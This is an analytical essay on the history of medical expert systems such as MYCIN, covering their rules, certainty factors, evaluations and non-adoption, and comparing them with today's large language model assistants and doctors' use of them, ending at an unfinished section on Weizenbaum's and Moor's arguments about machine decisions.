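# Ethical debates over medical expert systems and what they mean for large language models

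## Medical expert systems and how they differ from today's AI assistants

Medical expert systems are computer programs that give advice about a patient by applying rules or facts that specialists have written down. Researchers built the first of them in the early 1970s. For the next 25 years, doctors, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists argued about who should be responsible for wrong advice, whether a program should have to explain its conclusions, whether doctors who relied on it would lose their skill, and whether a machine should make medical decisions at all. General assistants such as ChatGPT, which answer questions on any subject, including medicine, have revived these disputes. But these assistants work quite differently, without hand-written rules, so arguments that held for expert systems may not hold for them.

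The best known of the early programs is MYCIN, which advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious bacterial infection. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student at Stanford University, developed it from 1972 with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. Doctors needed such advice. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the group's 1984 book about the project, cites a review of 340 patients on antibiotics and similar drugs in one community hospital, in which a panel of experts judged 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. Doctors also had to treat very sick patients before they knew which bacterium was responsible, because a laboratory usually needed a day or two, sometimes longer, to identify it. MYCIN did well in tests, but no hospital took it into routine use.

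An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and facts, and the inference engine is the general-purpose code that applies them. One MYCIN rule runs roughly as follows: if the identity of the organism is uncertain, and it is rod-shaped, grows in air and gives a negative result on the Gram stain (a standard dye test), then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the family that includes *E. coli*. The inference engine contains none of this medical knowledge, so a specialist could add or correct a rule without anyone rewriting the program. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

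### A consultation with MYCIN

MYCIN works backwards from the question it has to settle to the facts that would settle it. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, described the starting point as a single "goal rule". Under this rule, if some organism in the patient requires treatment and the program has also considered organisms that no culture has revealed, the program lists the drugs that might work and chooses the best. Otherwise it reports that the patient needs no treatment.

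To test the first condition, the program searches for rules whose conclusions bear on it. It finds a rule that an organism requires treatment if it is causing significant disease. Five more rules bear on significance. Under one of them, an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile, such as the blood. No rule can work out where a sample came from, and only the doctor can supply that fact, so the program displays a question on the terminal.

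The program repeats this procedure for every condition of every rule it tries, so its questions vary with the patient. When one condition fails, the program drops the rule without checking the remaining conditions. Shortliffe made two exceptions to this scheme. The program asks the doctor for laboratory results first and tries to deduce them only if the doctor does not have them. It also always asks a few basic questions about each patient and each culture early, because doctors were annoyed when it did not.

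*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session from June 1978 about a real Stanford patient, a 34-year-old man. The program played no part in his actual treatment. The session has 43 numbered questions. The first ones covered his name, age, sex and race, followed by culture results. The user entered one sample of cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain and spinal cord, in which no organism had been seen under the microscope. The user then confirmed recent neurological symptoms and signs, and the program linked the sample to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. The next questions came from the program's meningitis rules and covered chest X-ray, rash, contagious contacts, cell counts in the fluid and past surgery.

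In question 35, the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. This was the last of six conditions in a rule, and the program had already settled the other five. The user answered yes, so the rule added evidence for several bacteria, including *E. coli* at 0.75 and *Klebsiella* at 0.5. Question 39 was about burns, and another yes triggered a rule that added 0.5 for *Pseudomonas*. Including the pneumococcus, the program now suspected four bacteria, none of them confirmed by laboratory tests. It asked about allergies, kidney function and body weight, then recommended 3.5 grams of ampicillin every four hours and 119 milligrams of gentamicin every eight hours, calculated for a 70-kilogram man. When the user rejected ampicillin, the program suggested penicillin instead.

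The user never had to write a sentence. The program compared each reply with a list of expected answers, then with a dictionary of synonyms, then ran a spelling corrector, which in this session turned "MAEL" into "MALE". If all of that failed, it repeated the question with sample answers. Shortliffe made the questions rigid because a doctor who had to name the infection freely might type "a meningeal inflammation that is probably of infectious origin", and the program would have to recognise meningitis in the phrase. It therefore asked a yes-or-no question about whether there was evidence of meningitis. The user could also type a command at any question to see the rule that prompted it.

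### Certainty factors

Few medical rules hold without exception. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the same 1984 book, Cohen and Axline phrased theirs with words like "suggests" or "lends credence to", and the group had to turn such words into numbers. The group used certainty factors, which range from -1 to 1. A value of 1 means the evidence establishes the conclusion, -1 means it rules the conclusion out, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence for and against is equal. Doctors could also rate their certainty in their own answers on a scale of ten.

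Within a single rule, the "if" part is only as strong as its weakest condition, and the program multiplies that condition's value by the rule's own factor. If a rule's three conditions hold at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and the specialist gave the rule a factor of 0.8, the conclusion receives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Often several rules support one conclusion. If the first contributes X and the second Y, both positive, the program computes

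Z = X + Y(1 − X).

Two rules that support the same conclusion with values of 0.6 and 0.4 combine to give 0.6 + 0.4(1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The term in brackets is the doubt remaining after the first rule, and the second rule removes 40% of it. A third rule at 0.5 would halve the remaining 0.24 and raise the total to 0.88. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, which never exceeds 1 but approaches it quickly when many weak rules agree.

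The group had more trouble with conflicting evidence. At first the program totaled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring an organism to 0.999, but a single opposing rule at 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just below the 0.2 level at which MYCIN began to treat a fact as known. One opposing rule could therefore cancel the effect of any number of supporting rules. Around 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the group, changed the formula for combining certainty factors of opposite sign to (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|)), which leaves the same organism above 0.99.

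The numbers are not probabilities, though they look like them. They largely ignore how common a disease was to begin with, and they mix likelihood with how much harm a mistake would do. In the burn rule from the consultation, for example, the rule's author gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight to make sure that treatment would cover it, because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics, even though other bacteria also infect burned patients. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1985) also showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas that combined them.

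This mattered less for MYCIN than one might expect. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, both of the Stanford group, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. With only four possible values from 0 to 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases and the recommended drugs changed in one. This is partly because one antibiotic can kill many kinds of bacteria, so the treatment can be right even when the diagnosis is somewhat off. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) argued that errors might matter more in other fields. The Stanford group accepted this point and doubted that the method could be trusted to pick a single best diagnosis.

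### Other programs of the period

Four other projects recur in the debates. At the University of Leeds, F. T. de Dombal and colleagues built a program for patients with sudden abdominal pain. It calculated the probability of each of a few diagnoses from earlier patients' records rather than applying a specialist's rules, so it was not strictly an expert system. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial of the program in eight centres with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients.

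INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was designed to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, reported that its knowledge base contained over 500 disease profiles and had taken 15 person-years of work, but judged the program not yet reliable enough for clinical use. Its successor was Quick Medical Reference (QMR). Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference*, treats the two as one project that began in 1971.

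DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital introduced in 1986, turns a patient's findings into a ranked list of possible diagnoses. By 1994, DXplain and QMR were both commercial products.

ONCOCIN, a later Stanford program that grew out of the MYCIN work, advised on drug treatment for cancer patients. In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, Szolovits and Pauker mention it as one of the few such projects whose developers designed an information system around the advice program, so that doctors had less to type.

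### How a large language model answers

A general assistant is built on a large language model (LLM), which has no knowledge base of the kind MYCIN had. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of text. The model predicts the next token, which may be a word or part of a word, and an algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. After many repetitions, those numbers capture much of what the text contains, including medicine, but no single number stands for a medical fact. Further training, in which people or other programs grade the model's replies, steers it towards useful answers.

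When someone types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore bring differently worded answers, and sometimes different advice. Current assistants may also search the web or write out long reasoning before they reply. The search results are added to the text the model continues, and the model generates the reasoning word by word, as it does the answer.

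Developers can put written rules into that text. *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* (2026) describes a system for acute inflammation of the gallbladder. Its standing instructions list the thresholds of a clinical guideline, such as a fever above 38 °C, and require a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each answer. These written rules resemble MYCIN's, but MYCIN's inference engine tests each condition mechanically, whereas an LLM treats the instructions as text that makes some continuations more likely than others. The LLM will usually comply, but nothing guarantees this unless the developers add separate software to check the thresholds. The LLM also writes the confidence score the same way it writes the rest of the answer, whereas MYCIN calculates its certainty factors from other numbers that anyone can look up.

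### Five differences

The old arguments may turn on five contrasts between these two kinds of program.

1. MYCIN had a narrow subject, and a general assistant has no limit to its subject. The narrowness did some of MYCIN's work for it. As Szolovits and Pauker point out, leaving a serious infection untreated is usually far riskier than treating it, so MYCIN could recommend drugs against every strong suspect without deciding which was the true culprit. Few areas of medicine allow that. Even INTERNIST-1, the broadest of the early programs, stopped at the edge of internal medicine and contained only the diseases that its developers had entered one at a time. Nobody drew up a comparable list for a general assistant, so nobody can say exactly which medical questions it is fit to answer.

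2. An expert system has rules that a person can read, and an LLM has none. A doctor who disliked a MYCIN recommendation could find the rule responsible and the group could change it. There is no equivalent line to find in an LLM. This is not wholly new, however. Kulikowski, in *Artificial Intelligence Methods and Systems for Medical Consultation*, was already complaining that statistical and pattern-recognition programs took a "black box" approach, since they turned a patient's findings into a score and ranked the diagnoses by that alone. The Leeds program belonged to the statistical family, so critics of opaque advice had a target well before LLMs.

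3. The early programs addressed doctors, and anyone can use a general assistant. MYCIN's questions about stains and cell counts assume somebody who has examined the patient, has the laboratory report to hand and can throw out bad advice. Later tools still kept their audiences apart: *ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes* distinguishes symptom checkers, generally meant for the public, from diagnosis generators meant for clinicians. A general assistant offers the same box to a consultant and to a frightened parent at night, and it may have no way to tell which of them is typing.

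4. MYCIN took typed answers to fixed questions, and a general assistant takes free conversation. The old method was slow. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* notes that clinicians typically ran QMR and similar programs separately from the patient's record and had to go through a lengthy process of data entry. According to Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, each program also required its own developer's vocabulary. Free conversation removes that burden, and with it a safeguard that was easy to overlook. MYCIN asked about allergies and kidney function before it named a dose, and it would have asked whether or not the doctor thought them relevant. A general assistant may well ask too, but it can also answer from whatever the person happened to mention.

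5. An expert system's knowledge came from specialists whom one could name, and an LLM's comes from a vast body of text. Jack Myers, the physician whose reasoning INTERNIST-1 set out to copy, recalls in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that wags nicknamed the project "Jack in the box". MYCIN's meningitis rules carry the name of their author, the physician Victor Yu, and some carry a justification and a reference as well. One rule on fungal meningitis includes the patient's race among its conditions and cites a 1976 journal article in support. A reader who objects to that can see the condition, see who put it there and on what evidence, and take it out. Reliance on a few people had its own cost. Jan Aikins, another member of the Stanford group, warned colleagues in 1976 that specialists on the East Coast would probably not accept the certainty factors that Stanford's specialists had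 chosen. An LLM draws on both coasts, along with textbooks, outdated advice and strangers' opinions, and if a similar assumption about race has found its way into the model, there is no author to ask and no line to delete.

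## How well MYCIN performed and why hospitals never used it

The Stanford group formally tested MYCIN's advice three times in the 1970s, designing each new test to fix faults in the previous one. In the last test, published in 1979, MYCIN's prescriptions received a higher rating than those of any of the nine human prescribers. By then the group had stopped working on the program.

### Two early tests

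By 1973 the group had run perhaps a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through MYCIN, correcting the rules whenever a problem appeared. Cohen and Axline were increasingly impressed, but the group wanted evidence beyond their praise. Shortliffe asked five infectious disease doctors at Stanford to criticise the program's advice on 15 cases, as the group later recounted in *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the 1984 book. Each doctor personally ran the first case through MYCIN, then read printouts of its questions and advice for the other 14. The program's approval rating was just under 75%.

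It was unclear whether this result was good. The group had wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before any doctor used it on a patient, but it did not know how often experts approve of each other's advice. The judges also knew that they were assessing a computer, and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than a human consultant. They all worked at Stanford, where prescribing habits and bacterial resistance to drugs might differ from those elsewhere.

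For a second test in the mid-1970s, the group recruited ten judges, five from other centres, paid them a small fee and sent them copies of 15 patients' charts. MYCIN's rules had improved considerably since the first test, yet approval was again about 75%. Some judges took more than a year to return their forms. Some of the judges' comments were about whether computers belonged in medicine. One judge doubted that the program had an adequate sense of how sick the patient was, and added, "You'd have to see a patient like this in order to judge."

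The group began to suspect that 75% was close to the highest score possible, because experts disagree so much. To test this, it had to have the judges rate human prescriptions alongside MYCIN's without knowing which were which.

### The blinded meningitis study

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, reports how MYCIN performed on ten past cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked the cases from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. They had to be difficult and varied, with no more than three viral cases and at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The group wrote a detailed summary of each case up to the point of treatment and entered only that information into MYCIN.

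The same summaries went to eight people at Stanford with no connection to the project: five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow in the field, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student. They could consult any book and take as long as they liked. Their eight answers, MYCIN's recommendation and the treatment the patient actually received made ten prescriptions for each case.

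Eight specialists from other institutions who had published on treating meningitis judged the prescriptions. For each case they wrote down their own choice of drugs, then read the ten prescriptions in random order and a uniform format. Nobody told them that one prescriber was a computer program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable, and the first two ratings counted as acceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

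| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most judges approved (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Doctors who treated the patient | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
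| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five specialists, all Stanford faculty, averaged 55.5% under the same rules, below the 75% that had disappointed the group.

Five of the seven misses in the last column came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis, for which five of the human prescribers chose ineffective drugs or none. The patient had had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission, a clue that was easy to overlook. MYCIN checks for such clues in every case, so it does not leave out a rare disease that is in its knowledge base.

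MYCIN also prescribed few drugs. The doctors who had treated these patients never missed a treatable organism either, but they did so by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra antibiotics can be toxic and can lead to further infections. But in all three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority of the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half the judges wanted a second drug or a different combination. One of the three was a four-to-four tie between penicillin alone and penicillin plus chloramphenicol.

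### What ten cases can and cannot show

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, which is far too small to show that it was better. It tied with the county hospital's doctors on the number of cases in which a majority of evaluators approved the treatment. Yu and colleagues did find a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but this is not surprising because one of them was a student who scored 30%, and it does not show that MYCIN beat the specialists. The 80 ratings also provide less information than 80 independent ratings would, because they are eight opinions on each of ten prescriptions.

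MYCIN's record of missing no organisms is even less secure. A prescriber who misses the organism in one case out of five would still have about a one in ten chance of missing none in ten cases. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases was a small number and explained that they were limited by the judges' time, since each judge had to work through ten complicated cases and rate 100 prescriptions. They also said that informal tests on several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence.

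The group counted MYCIN's advice as "acceptable" when it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. It rejected two other main standards, which were whether MYCIN identified the organism that the laboratory eventually found and whether the patient recovered. No expert would have foreseen some rare organisms, and patients sometimes die on the best available treatment or recover on the wrong one.

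But the experts often disagreed. Reed Letsinger, then a graduate student in the group, reanalyzed the data in 1979 and found that two judges picked at random would disagree four times out of ten about whether a prescription was acceptable. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions there was no two-thirds majority either way. In 37 of the 800 ratings a judge was inconsistent, for instance by rejecting a treatment identical to the one the judge had just recommended. Some of these judges had probably objected to the dose, although their instructions were to consider only the choice of drugs.

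Letsinger also scored the judges' own prescriptions, using the other judges' ratings wherever a judge had chosen the same treatment as one of the ten prescribers. The judges averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. These scores may overstate their skill, because judges could read the ten prescriptions before writing down their own, and the group suspected that some had been reminded of treatments that way.

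The study is evidence only that MYCIN, given a written summary of a difficult meningitis case, chose drugs about as well as Stanford's specialists and much better than a student. It did not test the program on routine patients, or with facts supplied by a tired doctor rather than a researcher. Nobody had yet treated a patient on MYCIN's advice, so the study could not show whether patients would do better.

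### Did fear of lawsuits keep MYCIN out of hospitals?

MYCIN's builders decided against a clinical trial because they expected doctors to reject the program for "mundane reasons". Their paper *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* says that the program was fully operational and that a trial would have taken relatively little extra work. Lawsuits were not among the reasons they gave, though a common explanation for why hospitals never used MYCIN is that they feared being sued, since nobody knew who would be responsible for a wrong prescription.

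One reason was that doctors did not feel they needed help. The group had evidence that doctors often prescribed antibiotics badly, but most doctors seemed satisfied with their own choices, and the group doubted that they would go out of their way for a second opinion.

Getting that opinion was also laborious. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and answer typed questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The MYCIN group considered connecting the machines but lacked the resources, and it knew that SUMEX, the research computer on which MYCIN ran, could not give doctors a reliable service anyway. When SUMEX was busy, the pauses between questions could stretch a consultation to 30 minutes or an hour. Doctors could not speed it up by volunteering the crucial fact, because MYCIN controlled the conversation. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher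 from France, built an addition called BAOBAB that let users describe the patient at the start, but it never worked well enough for the group to include it.

The project was short of staff and money too. Axline and Yu were both leaving Stanford just as MYCIN needed rules for other kinds of infection, and it was hard to get funding to enlarge the knowledge base of a program that was already large and competent. The builders also admitted that they had lost interest. They had found weaknesses in MYCIN's design as a piece of computer science and preferred to work on those in a new program.

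From late 1978, MYCIN was useful only for demonstrations and student projects. Within five years its drug knowledge was out of date, because new antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, had changed the treatment of many common infections. Any hospital that had adopted the program would have needed someone to keep updating its rules.

These recollections come from people who had since built a successor meant to solve exactly these problems, so they may have given practical obstacles more weight than an outsider would. But the account is first-hand and detailed, and some of it is unflattering to its authors. Yu and colleagues also listed "legal implications" among the questions still open in 1979. In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, a 1984 survey of the field, Shortliffe and Clancey named legal liability as a major barrier to medical advice programs in general, along with the difficulty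 of connecting them to patient databases and of training users. Most likely, liability worried the field but did not stop MYCIN. Its builders gave up before any hospital had to decide whether to use it, though a hospital might well have raised liability if they had continued.

Shortliffe and Clancey also set out seven things that the developers of such a program should demonstrate, in order:

1. Doctors need help with the task.
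2. The program performs as well as an expert.
3. Doctors can use it easily.
4. Doctors go back to it when they are free not to.
5. It changes how they treat patients.
6. Patients are better off.
7. The benefits justify the cost.

They knew of no program that had rigorously passed all seven steps. Most had been tested only at step 2, where MYCIN's formal testing also ended.

### ONCOCIN's redesign for the clinic

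The group's next program, ONCOCIN, started with the steps that MYCIN had never reached. Design work began in July 1979 with a study of how information moved through Stanford's cancer clinic, and the program went into limited use there in May 1981. The group chose chemotherapy trials as its subject partly because patients in them follow written plans called protocols, so much of the knowledge was already on paper in an orderly form.

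Doctors in the clinic already filled in a paper chart, the flow sheet, at every visit. ONCOCIN put the same chart on a screen, so the program replaced a task instead of adding one. Doctors needed 30 minutes of training and spent 5 to 7 minutes at the terminal per visit. They entered data on a small pad of 21 keys, with the numbers arranged as on a push-button telephone because the designers could assume everyone had used one. One part of the software collected the entries while another worked out a treatment, so the recommendation was usually ready when the doctor finished typing. Unlike in a MYCIN consultation, the doctor could enter items in any order, and could leave any of them blank except white cell count, platelet count and recent radiation treatment.

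The first version still annoyed doctors. It interrupted them to ask for information that was not on the usual form, so the group moved those questions to a less obtrusive place and made them optional. It also required a justification for tiny changes of dose, such as rounding to a convenient pill size, so the group's cancer specialists defined a range within which doctors did not have to give one. Doctors asked whether the program could write the progress note for each visit. The group installed a printer and added this feature, which saved doctors from dictating notes and immediately made the program more attractive to them. The notes also gave doctors a reason to enter the data carefully.

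ONCOCIN did not lead to wide use of similar programs, at least not quickly. In a 1987 *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits found that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians.

### What doctors expected in 1980

While designing ONCOCIN, its builders also tried to find out what doctors wanted. In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe reported 146 physicians' answers to a questionnaire about computer consultation programs. Of these physicians, 85 had signed up for a two-day Stanford course on computing in medicine in August 1980. The other 61 were the 41% who replied out of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors in the surrounding area.

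One set of 17 statements described possible effects of such programs, and the doctors marked how far they agreed with each. Scores on this expectations scale run from −2 to +2, and a negative score means that the doctors thought the effect likely.

| Possible effect of consultation programs | Average score | Doctors' view |
|---|---|---|
| More government control of doctors' practices | −0.26 | Likely |
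| Patients will blame the program for errors | −0.23 | Likely |
| Higher cost of care | −0.14 | Likely |
| Threat to personal and professional privacy | 0.02 | Evenly balanced |
| Serious legal and ethical problems, such as malpractice | 0.32 | Unlikely |
| "Cookbook medicine" and weaker judgment | 0.43 | Unlikely |
| Less need for specialists | 0.99 | Unlikely |
| Less efficient use of the doctor's time | 1.05 | Unlikely |

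The top three fears were mild. Their averages are close to zero and individual answers varied widely, so many doctors must have disagreed with the majority. The result on legal trouble adds a little evidence against the lawsuit explanation, although it is also an average, and many respondents will have been worried. The doctors' confidence about their own time is surprising, since MYCIN could take an hour. But 46% of them had never used a computer, and they were judging a program they had to imagine.

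A second set of 15 statements concerned what a program should be able to do. On this scale, a positive score means that the doctors considered a feature important. The ability to explain its advice came first, at 1.42, followed by being portable enough to use at any time and place, at 1.14. Voice command in place of typing scored only 0.26. The doctors did not insist that a program never get a diagnosis wrong (−0.45) or never make an error in treatment (−0.25). They most firmly rejected the statement that such a program should become the standard for acceptable medical practice (−0.80).

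The sample leaned towards people who were interested. Those who had signed up for the course had higher expectations than those who had not, and academics were more hopeful than doctors in private practice, who made up most of the profession. Doctors less than ten years out of medical school were more hopeful than those with 10 to 20 years' experience. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason why a national survey would turn out very differently, but conceded in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty to the country's physicians.

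### How many doctors use LLMs in 2026

Doctors use AI far more widely now than in MYCIN's time. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February. It found that 72% used at least one of 17 listed AI applications, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's headline figure is 81% because it covers "awareness or use" and includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Many of the listed applications are for paperwork, such as billing codes and visit notes. For tasks closer to MYCIN's, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12%.

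By November the figures were higher. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported a survey in which more than half of US physicians said they used AI daily, though few had clear rules for it. The survey came from Doximity, a professional network for doctors that offers AI tools and so has a commercial interest in the result.

OpenEvidence is an LLM-based service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. A study in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, counted its use by 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, between January 2024 and June 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the number of people using it each month rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period, and about 52% of all queries concerned clinical decisions.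 Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) adds that a third of physicians' questions were about treatment and fewer than one in seven about diagnosis. Relative to their numbers, physicians within ten years of graduation used it most. The study has commercial ties, since three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, but its counts come from the platform's records, which are better evidence of use than surveys that rely on doctors' memories.

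### Which obstacles have gone

Doctors felt little need for MYCIN, but that obstacle has largely disappeared with LLMs. About 90% of OpenEvidence's users return from one month to the next, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on the *JAMA* study. The kind of question they ask may explain part of the change. According to Nonalgorithmic, clinicians often asked about fields other than their own, and the share of such questions ranged from 35% in one specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. MYCIN offered help with a task doctors believed they already did well, whereas clinicians now ask LLMs about subjects in which they know they are weak.

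Doctors also no longer have to walk to a terminal. PYMNTS's *OpenEvidence Brings Hands-Free Medical AI to 860,000 Clinicians* describes a service that runs on a phone and answers spoken questions aloud. It offers the portability that doctors ranked second in 1980, as well as voice command, which they cared about much less.

Doctors now have less to retype. A general question about a drug takes little typing, but a doctor who wants advice on a particular patient must still enter the details unless the software already has them. Companies are solving this much as ONCOCIN's designers did, by attaching advice to something doctors already do. The Miami Herald reported in 2026 that UpToDate, a reference work many doctors consulted long before LLMs, now has a chatbot, and that Abridge, whose software writes up patient visits, is adding decision support.

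Paying for upkeep is no longer the problem it was for a university group between grants. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported that OpenEvidence was offering three new models free to US clinicians. Its service also draws on current journals, so it does not depend on a specialist like Yu to write each new rule. But constant updating makes the product hard to test. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, noted that a finding about one version may not hold for the next. MYCIN's rules in 1979 stayed the same throughout its trial.

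Liability is as unsettled as it was in 1980. Physicians in the American Medical Association's survey put clear rules on liability for errors among their top priorities for regulation, and most were using AI without such rules. This makes it less likely that legal doubt alone would have kept a quick and convenient MYCIN out of use. The comparison is imperfect, because a doctor can now sign up for a free service on their own, while a hospital in 1978 would have had to install the program and take responsibility for it.

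Today's tools have met Shortliffe and Clancey's seven steps in a different order from MYCIN. They have clearly passed step 4, since doctors return to them by choice, but the evidence on the other steps is thin. The systematic review found only 11 studies of OpenEvidence, in which the platform often reinforced a clinician's decision rather than changing it. The *JAMA* study describes use but did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients benefited.

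The results conflict even on step 2. In September 2026 one of OpenEvidence's models became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. But Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reported that OpenEvidence and UpToDate's assistant did worse than general models when researchers at NYU Langone Health tested them on three sets of clinical questions. The French commentary points out that most published evaluations concern diagnosis and exam questions, and that the tools' reliability in choosing a treatment or a dose, which physicians ask about most, remains largely unknown. Choice of treatment was the only thing the MYCIN group tested blind.

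## Whether a machine should make medical decisions

Some of the specialists who judged MYCIN in the mid-1970s questioned whether computers belonged in medicine at all, however good the program's prescriptions were. Meanwhile, computer scientists and philosophers were arguing about whether there are decisions people should never hand to a machine. Within medicine, the dispute narrowed to whether a doctor, rather than a program, must always make the final decision. The answer depends partly on how well doctors do with a program's help compared with how well doctors and programs each do alone, which researchers can measure.

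### Weizenbaum's objection

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. In its best-known form it imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's remarks into questions. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, explains that the program scanned each sentence for keywords, ranked them and applied a rule attached to the most important one. "Everybody" outranked "I" because people who say "everybody" often have one person in mind, so the program might reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". It had no knowledge of psychology, but people confided in it, and Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly they became emotionally involved.

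In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should keep computers away from certain tasks, including psychotherapy. He could see no limit to the intelligence a computer might in principle reach, and accepted that computers can make psychiatric judgments and may sometimes make correct ones. But he objected that they would make these judgments "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

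John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, reviewed Weizenbaum's book and could not see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but does the patient terrible harm. He feared that machine therapy would do a similar but hidden harm. Surgeons, he argued, have to distance themselves from patients while they cut, and after many years some come to see everyone, including themselves, as objects. Patients who took their troubles to a machine would be led to see themselves the same way, and a society that accepted such therapy would end up with a poorer idea of what a human being is. Weizenbaum also thought that a computer's intelligence must always remain alien to some human concerns, because it acquires its knowledge through a different experience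 of the world.

Buchanan (1976), one of MYCIN's builders, reduced Weizenbaum's argument to two premises and a conclusion in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever language cannot describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

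Buchanan thought the first premise was much harder to apply than it looked, since people sometimes want others to treat them as anonymous, as they do when they vote. Even if the second premise is true, it shows only that computers cannot do everything people can, not that using one is always worse than relying on the person available. Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that the worst human decision maker is preferable to the best possible program. Buchanan instead proposed making programs safer to use. They should be able to show their reasoning, and the people in charge of them should understand that reasoning and be willing to overrule it.

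According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), Weizenbaum argued in his book that however intelligent machines become, "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans". In a passage from the book quoted in The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, he made a more cautious claim, which better computers could overturn, that because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

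The strong claim is most persuasive where the relationship is part of the treatment. A patient whose doctor consulted MYCIN would never have met the program. Choosing between penicillin and ampicillin hardly affects anyone's idea of what it means to be human, but psychotherapy does, and so does deciding with a dying patient whether to stop treatment. General assistants talk to patients directly, so in this respect they are closer to ELIZA than to MYCIN. But Weizenbaum's fear that machine therapy must make patients see themselves as objects is a prediction about patients, and in his reply to McCarthy he supported it only with the comparison to surgeons. It could be false for many patients, including some who feel that their doctors already treat them as objects.

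### Moor's answer: test the machine

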